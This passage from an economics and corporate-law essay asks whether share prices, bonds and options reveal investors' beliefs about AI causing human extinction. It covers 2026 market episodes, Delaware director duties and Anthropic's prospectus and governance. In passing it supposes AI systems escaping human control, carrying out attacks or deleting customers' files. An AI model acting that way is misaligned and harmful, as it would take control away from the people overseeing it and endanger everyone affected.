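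Some tickets would be valid only if a particular event had just happened, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. Suppose an ordinary resort ticket costs $1,000, while one valid only after such a break costs $20. Traders apparently think there is about a 2% chance of a break. Now suppose a refuge ticket with the same condition costs $120, and that in peaceful times people would enjoy the refuge as much as the resort. Buyers are paying an extra $100 for a 2% chance of needing protection, so the protection would be worth $5,000 to them after a break. If they value a statistical life at $10 million, they must think the refuge would then improve their chance of survival by one in 2,000.

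The price of a refuge ticket, unlike a share price, depends on how much people value their lives, because the ticket might keep its owner alive.

The comparison with the resort removes the effects of interest rates and general wealth, but Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* acknowledges other complications. The ticket's owner might not arrive in time, or the people running the refuge might turn her away. One reader objected that those in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson also expects the scheme to need a subsidy, because ticket sales would not cover its costs.

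The tickets can measure only dangers that the refuge might withstand. If an AI could find and kill everyone in the mine, a higher chance of that disaster would not make a place there more valuable. Hanson suggests building several levels of refuge, so that traders could compare mild disasters with extreme ones. Even tickets to the strongest refuge would measure only the risk of near-extinction, and somebody would have to guess how much worse a disaster could get.

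### How much warning a trader needs

Even a visible threat might not cause much selling. In The Diff's *How Should You Trade a Nuclear War?*, a missile is heading for New York. Foreign investors would sell American shares, but a New Yorker should buy them, because she will make money if it is a false alarm and will be dead anyway if the missile hits. When the threat is extinction, every investor is in the New Yorker's position. Prices would still fall if people sold shares to spend the money or if fear disrupted business, but bargain hunters would limit the fall.

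Professional investors have little reason to correct this. A fund manager who bets on extinction may lose her job if she is wrong, and if she is right she will not live to collect a bonus. Pessimists who bet their own money tend to lose it. Peter Thiel wrote in a 2008 essay for the Hoover Institution that people who predicted financial doom had been wrong for so long that they had little left to invest. A pessimist who correctly believes the yearly risk is 3% has a better than even chance of looking wrong for twenty years.

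Small price movements are therefore not very reassuring. American share prices changed little during the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and some people conclude that the danger was small. Econlib (2017) argues that even if the crisis raised the risk of nuclear war by only one percentage point, it was still among the worst events in American history. If such a war would have killed everyone, the extra point should have lowered share prices by about 1%, as much as they fall on an ordinary bad day.

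How much trading can reveal about investors' beliefs about extinction depends on how much warning they expect. Suppose they all believe that AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction within ten years, but that only a tenth of those catastrophes would make markets fall early enough for anyone to profit. A put bought as protection against AI would then pay in only 2% of futures. It would be worth about as much to investors who saw only a 2% chance of extinction but always expected enough warning to profit.

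Cowen's challenge is therefore a fair test for people who expect AI to do years of visible, survivable damage before it threatens everyone. They should be able to name a trade that would make money during those years, and they should become less confident if such trades keep losing money. Someone who expects a sudden end with no clear warning can profit only by taking out a long loan, which she may be unable to get and might not enjoy spending, so her failure to make money is not evidence that she is wrong.

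## What AI share prices can and cannot reveal

Few people can profit from a correct forecast of extinction, so share prices probably reflect little of what such forecasters know. It is therefore probably a mistake to read a rise in AI shares as a sign that AI is safe, or a fall as a sign of fear.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, argued that their price could not reflect either of the futures that the company's own staff expect. If AI kills everyone, nobody can sell the shares, and if it creates unimaginable abundance, money stops mattering. Buyers are therefore betting on a future between these two, in which AI does ordinary paid work. The newsletter is right that the payouts come from this middle future. But it overstates its case in adding that Anthropic "wouldn't be worth a dime" if the market took the other two seriously, because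 each of them lowers the price only in proportion to its probability.

The main difficulty is inferring from a company's market value how likely investors think the middle path is. A value of $1.5 trillion could mean that they are certain of the middle path and think the company is worth $1.5 trillion on it. It could equally mean that they give the middle path a 40% chance and think the company would be worth $3.75 trillion if it happens.

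### What moves an AI share

A change in a share price can be easier to interpret than the price itself, because it often follows a particular piece of news. But the same news can affect an AI company's future payouts in several ways.

| What investors revise | Shares in a company that develops AI | Shares in other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Profits from more capable AI | Rise | Chipmakers gain, and firms that AI might replace lose |
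| Regulation or a slower pace | Usually fall, but may rise if the rules keep rivals out | Chipmakers lose, and firms that AI might replace gain |
| Liability for accidents | Fall | Cybersecurity firms may gain |
| Stronger rivals | Fall | The rivals gain, and so do customers who pay less for AI |
| The probability of extinction | Fall by about 1% for each added percentage point | Fall by about the same percentage |

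A warning about dangerous AI can affect share prices in several ways at once. According to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, the danger may increase sales, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that such warnings might instead lead the White House to take a stake in an AI company, leaving other shareholders with less. Mark Malek of the investment firm Siebert worries more about an operational failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value a few years ago. None of these effects requires anyone to believe in extinction. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when Axios asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse.

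### A 16% rise while the danger doubles

More powerful AI can raise both profits and the probability of extinction. Suppose a company is worth 1 unit if its profits stay ordinary and 10 if AI multiplies them tenfold. Investors give the tenfold profits a 5% chance if humanity survives, and they put the extinction probability at 2%. For simplicity, a dollar is worth the same to them in every surviving future. The company's value is

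0.98 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10) = 1.421

Then a laboratory announces a much more capable model. Investors raise the chance of tenfold profits from 5% to 8% and the extinction probability from 2% to 4%. The value becomes

0.96 × (0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 10) = 1.651

The shares rise by 16% although the risk of extinction has doubled. Better profit prospects alone would have raised them by nearly 19%, and the extra risk takes only about 2% off that higher value. Someone who saw only the price could explain the rise equally well by assuming that the chance of tenfold profits had risen to 7.6% and the risk had not changed. The extinction probability would have to exceed 17% to cancel the gain from better profit prospects.

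By the same arithmetic, AI share prices can fall when extinction becomes less likely. If AI companies agreed to slow down, investors might lower the chance of tenfold profits from 5% to 3% and the probability of extinction from 2% to 1%. The shares' value would then fall 12%, from 1.421 to 1.257.

The same news often supports both hopes and fears about AI. According to The Business Times, METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated early in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited the estimate when it brought its forecasts forward by five months. Its co-founder Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. A buyer of Anthropic's shares could take the same estimate as a sign of better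 products and higher revenue.

### AI shares as insurance against AI

Some investors may buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. Kedrosky told Channel 4 News that Anthropic's share sale felt like "the last plane out of Saigon", a last chance to make money before something worse happened, perhaps to the buyer's job.

*Hedging the Singularity*, the paper that AI agents generated under Chen's direction, builds a model around this motive. In the model, a leap in AI productivity makes the economy boom but leaves the typical household poorer. Most of the gains go to people with private stakes in AI companies, such as founders' shares, which the household cannot buy. It can buy listed AI shares, but they protect it only partly.

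AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the leap and 32% afterwards. The leap also raises total dividends by half, so AI companies pay out 3.2 times as much as before, while other companies pay out only 1.2 times as much. AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money, so the household will pay extra for them now.

The table shows the model's share prices as multiples of annual dividends. If a leap were impossible, both kinds of share would trade at about 9.5 times dividends.

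| Yearly chance of a leap | AI shares, no extinction risk | AI shares, a fifth of leaps end in extinction | Other shares, no extinction risk | Other shares, a fifth of leaps end in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 13.8 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 17.4 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 20.5 | 13.3 | 12.0 |

At a 0.1% yearly chance of a leap, raising the conditional extinction risk from zero to 20% lowers the AI multiple from 10.4 to 10.2. With no extinction risk, raising the yearly chance of a leap from 0.1% to 0.5% raises the multiple from 10.4 to 15.5. Fear of losing income to AI can therefore raise AI share prices far more than fear of extinction lowers them. In every row, extinction risk narrows the gap between the two kinds of share.

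The size of that gap is not enough to work out the extinction risk, because prices in the model depend only on the chance of surviving a leap multiplied by the value of a dollar afterwards. Suppose a fifth of leaps end in extinction and the rest cut the household's consumption by 25%. Every share price would be the same if no leap ended in extinction and each one cut consumption by about 21%. Using the price of a safe bond as well would not help, because it depends on the same product.

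The table illustrates how the motive works and is not an estimate of what investors believe. Chen warns that another of the paper's results, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as written, although the error does not affect these multiples. The paper also notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. That is consistent with investors paying extra for protection, but the paper attributes part of the gap to technology companies' faster earnings growth.

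### October 1962

On the evening of Monday 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop ships from bringing more weapons. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, had closed that afternoon at about 569. It closed at about 558 on Tuesday, down nearly 2%. On Wednesday it closed at about 577, higher than before the speech, although the crisis lasted another four days.

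These movements have simpler explanations than fear of extinction, which would require investors to have added nearly two percentage points to the probability of extinction on Tuesday and taken off more than that on Wednesday. A limited war over Cuba could have reduced profits through higher taxes and price controls, even if every shareholder survived. Wednesday's buyers may have expected a settlement, since some Soviet ships had stopped short of the blockade. Share prices had also fallen by about a quarter between December 1961 and June 1962, so many of the most nervous owners may already have sold. Shares in companies with headquarters nearer the missiles lost more, which also suggests that investors were thinking about survivable damage.

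Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president put the chance of war between one in three and even. If investors agreed, and expected a war to kill everyone, their shares should have lost at least a third of their value. Investors may have thought war much less likely, expected to survive it, or had no better use for their money that week. The index is consistent with all three explanations.

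The most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, Saturday 27 October 1962, has no closing share price because the New York Stock Exchange did not open at weekends. That day, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. By the time trading resumed on Monday, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to remove the missiles, and the Dow rose to about 579.

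### September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that the people leading AI development believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Daily Excelsior's *Could AI Safety Fears Slow the Progress of Wall Street's Artificial Intelligence* reports that his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in which he asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him.

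Share prices moved sharply when markets opened on Monday 14 September. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers, fell 5.86%, according to a Korean report by 정 (2026), *AI 속도조절론에 뉴욕증시 희비 갈려⋯반도체 ↓ 보안주 ↑*. Among cybersecurity companies, CrowdStrike rose 13.9% to a record $235.38 and Palo Alto Networks rose 13.1% to $373.94. A fund of software and cybersecurity shares beat a fund of chip shares by 10.7 percentage points, the widest one-day gap on record.

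Investors seem to have sorted companies by how an AI slowdown would affect them. A laboratory that trains fewer models needs fewer chips. Exame's *A aposta de US$ 1 trilhão da IA enfrenta seu primeiro teste* (2026) attributes the rise in cybersecurity shares to Amodei's account of an AI attack in July, which reminded investors that more attacks might follow. ServiceNow, which sells business software, gained 7.4%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NOW, INTU, ADBE, CRM Stocks Surge As AI Pacing Debate Hammers Chips*. Many investors had feared that AI would replace such companies, and a Morningstar strategist called the prospect of slower progress "a stay of execution" for them.

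Even some of the biggest spenders on AI gained that morning, with Alphabet up almost 2% and Meta about 1.4% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the companies that own data centers could stop building new ones and collect the profits from those they have.

Extinction would end payouts from all these companies, so investors who newly feared it would have no reason to prefer CrowdStrike to Nvidia. The S&P 500 fell only 0.48%. Other news could easily explain that drop, since oil had passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. If investors took the promised slowdown seriously, they may even have thought extinction less likely on Monday than on Friday. Luria doubted that the companies would slow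 down, because none had announced a halt to training.

That day's prices could still reflect some fear of extinction. If investors had come to think extinction half a percentage point more likely, most shares would have fallen by about 0.5%. That increase in risk would mean 40 million expected deaths, but the fall would be very hard to spot on a day when the price of oil was also moving the market.

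### November 2026

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026, 34% above the $83 offering price, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. They fell below the offering price on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day, as *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports. By 3 December they had risen to $121.04, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

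The shares lost 34% from the first trade to the lowest point. If fear of extinction had caused the whole fall, investors would have had to decide within a week that humanity had an extra one-in-three chance of dying out, then change their minds a week later. Other companies would also have lost about a third of their value. Instead, the S&P 500 rose 4.7% on 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as its chief executive.

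There were plenty of financial reasons for the fall. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* lists a wider fall in technology shares, rising interest rates and competition from cheaper models that anyone can download. It also quotes a fund manager who thought the offering was overpriced. In Mint's *Don’t let the bounce fool you*, the strategist Ted Mortonson says that many funds had decided after the US midterm elections that spending on AI infrastructure would slow. They had sold technology shares or bet against them, so they had to buy quickly when prices started to rise.

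Mint mentions the AI safety debate as background. But Anthropic had published its warning about existential risk before the shares began trading, so the warning cannot explain why the price fell from $111.50 one week to $74 the next.

News about safety may have helped the recovery on 30 November, when the shares rose 15.86%. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) says that a new safety framework from Amodei had eased some investors' worries about how carefully Anthropic develops its models. But funds that copy the MSCI indexes also had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining those indexes, and several banks had recently recommended the shares. A more careful company might also face fewer lawsuits and lighter regulation, which would raise its expected profits even if nobody worried about extinction.

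### Records that only survivors keep

These episodes all come from a history in which humanity survived, and that affects what anyone can learn from them. In *Survival* (1995), Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Stephen Ross showed how a similar selection distorts ordinary financial data. Researchers usually study markets that still exist and leave out those that closed for good, so they overestimate the returns investors could have expected at the start.

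Extinction is the extreme version of this problem. Suppose shares return 7% in every year that humanity survives, but humanity has a 2% chance of going extinct each year. An investor's expected return is 0.98 × 1.07 − 1, or about 4.9%, because she gets nothing if humanity goes extinct. Yet any historian will find a return of 7%, as if there had been no danger. A longer record doesn't help, because every extra year in it is another year that humanity survived. When the Russian Revolution wiped out shareholders in St Petersburg, people abroad could record the losses, but nobody would be left to record the losses from extinction.

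The same selection makes selling in a crisis look like a mistake. Suppose each of ten crises carries a 10% risk of extinction, and shares fall by 10% in each one and recover when it passes. Humanity has about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. If it does, a chart of share prices will show that sellers lost money in every crisis and buyers made it, even though the sellers were right about the risk each time.

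Crisis prices are still useful despite survivorship bias. The closing price on 23 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, shows what investors would pay before anyone knew how the crisis would end, so the size of that day's fall is evidence about their beliefs. The later recovery provides little evidence of whether those beliefs were right. Even the sizes of such falls may mislead, because the crises that people survive to study are more likely to be mild.

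### Which prices would say more

Comparing several prices could rule out explanations that a single AI share price cannot. The table shows how four kinds of asset would respond to news under a simple pricing model, before any panic. Crash insurance here means a put option of the kind Cowen recommends.

| What investors come to expect | AI shares | Shares with little connection to AI | Long-term inflation-linked government bonds | Crash insurance |
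|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower AI progress | Fall | Little change | Rise | Little change |
| A disaster with many survivors | Depends on the disaster | Depends on the disaster | Rise | Costs much more |
| Extinction | Fall | Fall | Fall | Costs slightly less |

Fear of extinction would make crash insurance slightly cheaper, because its owner might not live to collect. If AI shares, unrelated shares and long-term bonds all fell after a warning but crash insurance did not become more expensive, fear of extinction would be a serious possible explanation.

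Fear of extinction should leave the difference between corporate and government bond yields roughly unchanged, because extinction would stop payments on both. In late November 2026, that difference was near its highest level since May 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing*. Bonds that CoreWeave, a heavily indebted data-center company, had issued in April were trading at about 72 cents on the dollar. Lenders were worried that AI companies would fail to repay them even if humanity survived.

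Even the full pattern would not distinguish complete abundance from extinction, and an unrelated rise in interest rates could produce a similar pattern for a day. Researchers could narrow the possibilities by asking the same investors, before and after an important announcement, how likely they think extinction is and how they expect AI to affect their own incomes. They could then compare the answers with those investors' trades.

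If share prices typically move by 1% a day for unrelated reasons, it would also take about 400 separate announcements to detect an average increase of a tenth of a percentage point in the extinction probability. Andrews and Farboodi's larger study of AI model releases covered 30.

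## What a board may do about a risk its share price does not carry

Share prices don't show how much shareholders would mind a higher risk of extinction, so a board deciding whether to add to that risk needs another way to weigh it against profit. It could maximize market value, which counts extinction only as lost dividends. It could do the same but refuse any project that raises the risk of catastrophe above a fixed ceiling. Or it could maximize shareholder welfare, which includes the shareholders' own survival.

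### Three instructions on the same projects

The table's ceiling is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a project causes human extinction. The typical shareholder has $10,000 in the company and a value of a statistical life of $10 million.

| Project | Maximize market value | Maximize it under a ceiling | Maximize shareholder welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payouts rise by 2%, extinction risk by 1 percentage point | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
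| Payouts rise by 2%, extinction risk by 0.05 percentage points | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| A cure halves the death rate but loses money, extinction risk rises by 1 percentage point | Refuse | Refuse | Probably accept |

The project with the smaller risk would earn the shareholder about $195 and expose her to a one-in-2,000 chance of death, which costs her $5,000. A board with a risk ceiling ignores that cost because the risk is below the ceiling. The cure would lower market value and exceed the ceiling. But people in Jones's model would accept far more than a one-percentage-point risk for such a cure if they could never get it more safely.

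A board that maximizes market value needs a good forecast of payouts but only a rough estimate of extinction risk. If it mistakes a 1% risk for a 0.5% risk, it misjudges the company's value by about half a percent. A board that maximizes shareholder welfare needs a far more precise estimate of that risk, because the shareholder in the table would support a 2% rise in payouts only if the added risk were below about one in 50,000. It must also judge how highly shareholders value their lives and how soon a safer version of the project might arrive.

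A ceiling is easier to apply only if the board can estimate a project's risk well enough to tell whether it is above or below the limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a similar benchmark for reactors, a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of serious damage to the core. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators. Nobody has failure rates for human extinction, so a board that wants to go ahead can probably find an estimate below the limit.

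A board that maximizes market value under a risk ceiling will also tend to take as much risk as the ceiling allows, because risk below it lowers market value only through the dividends that might be lost. If a ceiling of 0.1% applied to each project separately, twenty projects that each added 0.09 percentage points would all pass, and together they would create a risk of about 1.8%. The ceiling therefore has to cover everything the company does. Even then, ten companies that each reached that ceiling would create a total risk of about 1%.

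A company that sets its own ceiling on the probability of catastrophe can also raise it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company intends to have before it develops or releases more dangerous models, serves a similar purpose to such a ceiling, though its thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. According to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the original policy only implied that Anthropic would pause, and it let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones. Within a week SaferAI, which grades AI companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. According to the article, Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it loosened the policy. This is weak evidence that money was the reason, because the valuation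 was rising so fast that it would have been higher at almost any policy change.

### How share-based pay pulls

Executives who own shares have a personal reason to maximize market value. Anthropic's seven co-founders each held between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September 2026, including certain options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the $83 offering price, each stake was worth about $20 billion. The project that adds 2% to payouts and one percentage point to the risk of extinction would add nearly $200 million to the value of each stake.

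The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so a founder would keep about $40 million of that gain. A founder who thought only of herself would refuse the project if she valued her statistical life at more than about $4 billion, which is roughly the fortune she would have left. She might well value it that highly, since most people value their lives at many times their savings. But the pledge gives her another reason to accept, because the other $160 million could do a lot of good if humanity survives.

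Share options create a stronger incentive to take risks than shares do. Suppose an executive has the right to buy a share for $80 when the market price is $100, but cannot use it until the danger has passed. If the company does nothing, her option is worth $20. If it goes ahead with a risky project and humanity survives, the share is worth $102 and the option $22, so the option gains 10% while the share gains 2%. Extinction makes both worthless. A shareholder therefore breaks even on the project at an extinction risk of just under 2%, and the option holder at about 9%.

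Employees who own shares can put pressure on directors who own none. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Its directors had no duty to increase profits, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains. But Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity pressed for his return, and he was back five days after his dismissal.

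### Can shareholders sue a board for being too careful?

An ordinary Delaware board can give up a good deal of profit for safety. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors with no personal interest in a decision were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who can't rebut that presumption generally loses, even if the decision cost her money.

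The rule matters here because a small change in the estimated risk can determine whether a project raises or lowers market value. The 2% project raises market value if it adds a 1% risk of extinction, but lowers it slightly if the added risk is 2%. A director who honestly believes the higher figure can refuse the project and say that she was protecting the share price. A shareholder would find it very hard to prove that her estimate was unreasonable.

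A director's legal position would be weaker if she admitted that she was not trying to make money for shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two men who controlled Craigslist, the classified-ads website, had adopted a takeover defence to keep it a community service after their deaths. A Delaware judge cancelled the defence because directors of a for-profit company may not openly pursue a goal other than shareholder value. Even so, a director who sincerely tries to prevent a catastrophe is unlikely to owe damages. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law allows a company's charter to exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies have such a clause.

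Delaware law gives shareholder welfare less support. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider how its conduct affected his other investments. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the claim because directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that company. By this reasoning, a diversified shareholder cannot insist that a board consider the dividends she would lose from other companies, let alone the danger to her life. The board can still consider both if it can connect its decision to the company's long-term interests.

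A board has much less freedom when it sells the company. Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), an ordinary board that is selling control must seek the best price reasonably available. Suppose one buyer offers $1.6 trillion in cash for an AI company and plans to pursue the one-point project, while another offers $1.5 trillion and would leave it alone. The *Revlon* duty favours the reckless buyer. The old shareholders would not even lose future dividends if humanity went extinct, because they would already have sold their shares for cash.

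### Can they sue it for being too reckless?

Directors who accept the extinction risk are also fairly safe from lawsuits. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware directors have had to make a good-faith effort to oversee their company's most serious legal and safety risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after a listeria outbreak killed three people, the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, for allegedly having no system to monitor food safety.

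An AI company's board that never asked about catastrophic risk might be liable on similar grounds. A board that commissioned reports on the risk, discussed them and went ahead anyway probably would not be, unless the project broke the law. Delaware directors may not knowingly have their company break the law for profit, however large the profit. A legal ban on the project would therefore restrain even a board that had met its duty of oversight.

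Even a strong claim would do little to prevent extinction. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, and any damages compensate the company for a loss. The company would have no such loss until the extinction happened, when nobody would be left to sue. Shareholders could instead ask a judge to stop the project in advance, but the judge would have to overrule the directors based on a disputed forecast.

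### What changes for a public benefit corporation

Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Extinction would materially affect everyone, so the directors must consider the billions of people whose deaths the share price does not reflect, but the law doesn't specify how much weight their interests get. A board could refuse the 2% project because it means 80 million expected deaths, or accept it because AI might cure diseases.

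Section 365(b) protects the directors in either case if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." A shareholder could argue that nobody of sound judgment would risk human extinction for a 2% gain, and the board could reply that a rival would create the same risk anyway. No court has had to decide between these arguments. Under Section 365(c), owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when she balances these interests, so a founder with $20 billion at stake could still count as disinterested.

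The first ruling on how these duties apply to a sale of control came in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was short of cash. Its board let two lenders convert about $109 million of debt into shares at roughly $2.25 each, though the shares had been valued at $15.50 in 2021 (National Law Review, *Delaware Court Confirms- PBC Directors Need Not Maximize Shareholder Value*). The lenders could end up with about 85% of the company, and minority shareholders sued. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price does not apply to a public benefit corporation, and he dismissed the case under section 365(b). He left open whether judges should examine the board's balancing more closely in such a sale (Cooley, 2026).

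The ruling would help a public benefit corporation that turned down the reckless buyer's $1.6 trillion offer. But it comes from a single trial court, and the MPower dispute was about a rescue loan. Nobody yet knows how a judge would treat a board that gave up $100 billion to make humanity slightly safer.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so people who own no shares have no claim under the statute, even though extinction would kill them too. Shareholders who sue must own 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. They can pool their holdings to reach the minimum, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. At the offering price, $2 million bought about 24,100 Anthropic shares.

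### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI without sufficient safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, weaponize it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic acknowledged this concern "within our organization". Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

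The charter commits Anthropic to developing advanced AI "for the long term benefit of humanity". The 2021 version referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", according to Willison (2026). The new wording covers extinction more clearly, because an improvement that ends in everyone's death has no long-term benefit. The board still decides how much risk a given benefit is worth. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the prospectus, where Anthropic also says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve this purpose.

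Anthropic also warned investors that safety might cost them money. For the public benefit, it may delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. A draft that Reuters saw in September mentioned decisions that might conflict even with "long-term financial interests", The Straits Times reports. An ordinary board would be unwise to admit this after *eBay v. Newmark*.

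But Anthropic also wrote in the draft that it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*. This is plausible for failures that customers survive, such as a model deleting their files, but not for human extinction, because no customers would be left to punish the company.

### The limits of a risk factor

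US securities rules require a prospectus to describe what makes an investment in the company speculative or risky, so Anthropic had to present each danger as a possible loss to investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes several passages that end with some version of "could adversely affect our business". One concerns the danger that models improve too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safeguards in place.

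This works well for a lawsuit or a data breach, because the loss to the business is a large part of the harm, but that loss would be a tiny part of the harm from extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satire published before the prospectus, has a company advise investors to estimate the "terminal value" of its assets and then reconsider the word "terminal". The real problem is similar, since a company could comply fully with the rules by listing human extinction among the reasons its revenue might fall.

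Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic also chose to play down the danger. He complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only in the passive voice, which leaves out who creates the risk, and treats most AI alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) as ordinary engineering. In his view, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding like a normal company, and understated what it would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

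Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 pages, compared with 38 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. But most of Anthropic's pages concern survivable problems, such as scarce computing power, lost customers and cyberattacks. A long list also protects Anthropic from investors who might later claim that it had hidden something, so the length is weak evidence of how worried the board is. Anthropic's spending on safety would be better evidence. According to Hindustan Times, the September draft described safety work as "resource-intensive" but gave no figure. Anthropic had said separately that safety used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July.

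Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out the risks Anthropic's products pose to everyone else. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" to cover those. Public benefit corporations already have to report on their mission at least every two years, but the law doesn't require an independent audit of these reports.

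His proposal would improve disclosure of harms that have already happened. He bases it on a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with Oxfam from investigations, court cases, media and technical reports. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. Nobody can record an extinction this way, so a public statement based on past harms would omit it too. To cover it, the statement would have to include the company's forecast of how likely extinction is, who made the forecast, and what level of risk would make the board stop.

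### Who controls Anthropic's board

Public shareholders could not make Anthropic's board adopt any of the three instructions. They can hold at most 49.9% of the votes on general matters. The seven founders decide by majority how to vote a single special share that carries the other 50.1%. Four founders can therefore outvote all public shareholders combined, whether those shareholders want more profit or more caution.

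A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board, so the founders do not choose most of the directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. It holds a special share that pays no dividends and that the trustees can't sell, so they gain nothing from it when the company's market value rises. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

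The Trust's majority may be less secure than it sounds. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates a seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent, and the founders will probably control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) confirms that Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the trustees look better suited to good governance than to AI safety.

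This structure protects the board from impatient investors whether the board is cautious or reckless. If the founders and trustees disagreed about a dangerous project, the outcome would depend on that seventh director and on how willing the trustees were to replace the other directors.

### OpenAI's stricter wording

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but its certificate of incorporation contains a stronger rule. On safety and security, its board must consider only the company's mission and ignore shareholders' interests, CNA reports. Directors could not use the 2% rise in payouts to justify a one-percentage-point risk of extinction. They could still justify the risk by the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", if they believed that a careless rival would otherwise build it first.

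People who guard a mission can also misjudge what serves it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In a paper described by Fortune (2026), the "Ben & Jerry's risk" is that such guardians can hurt investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended.

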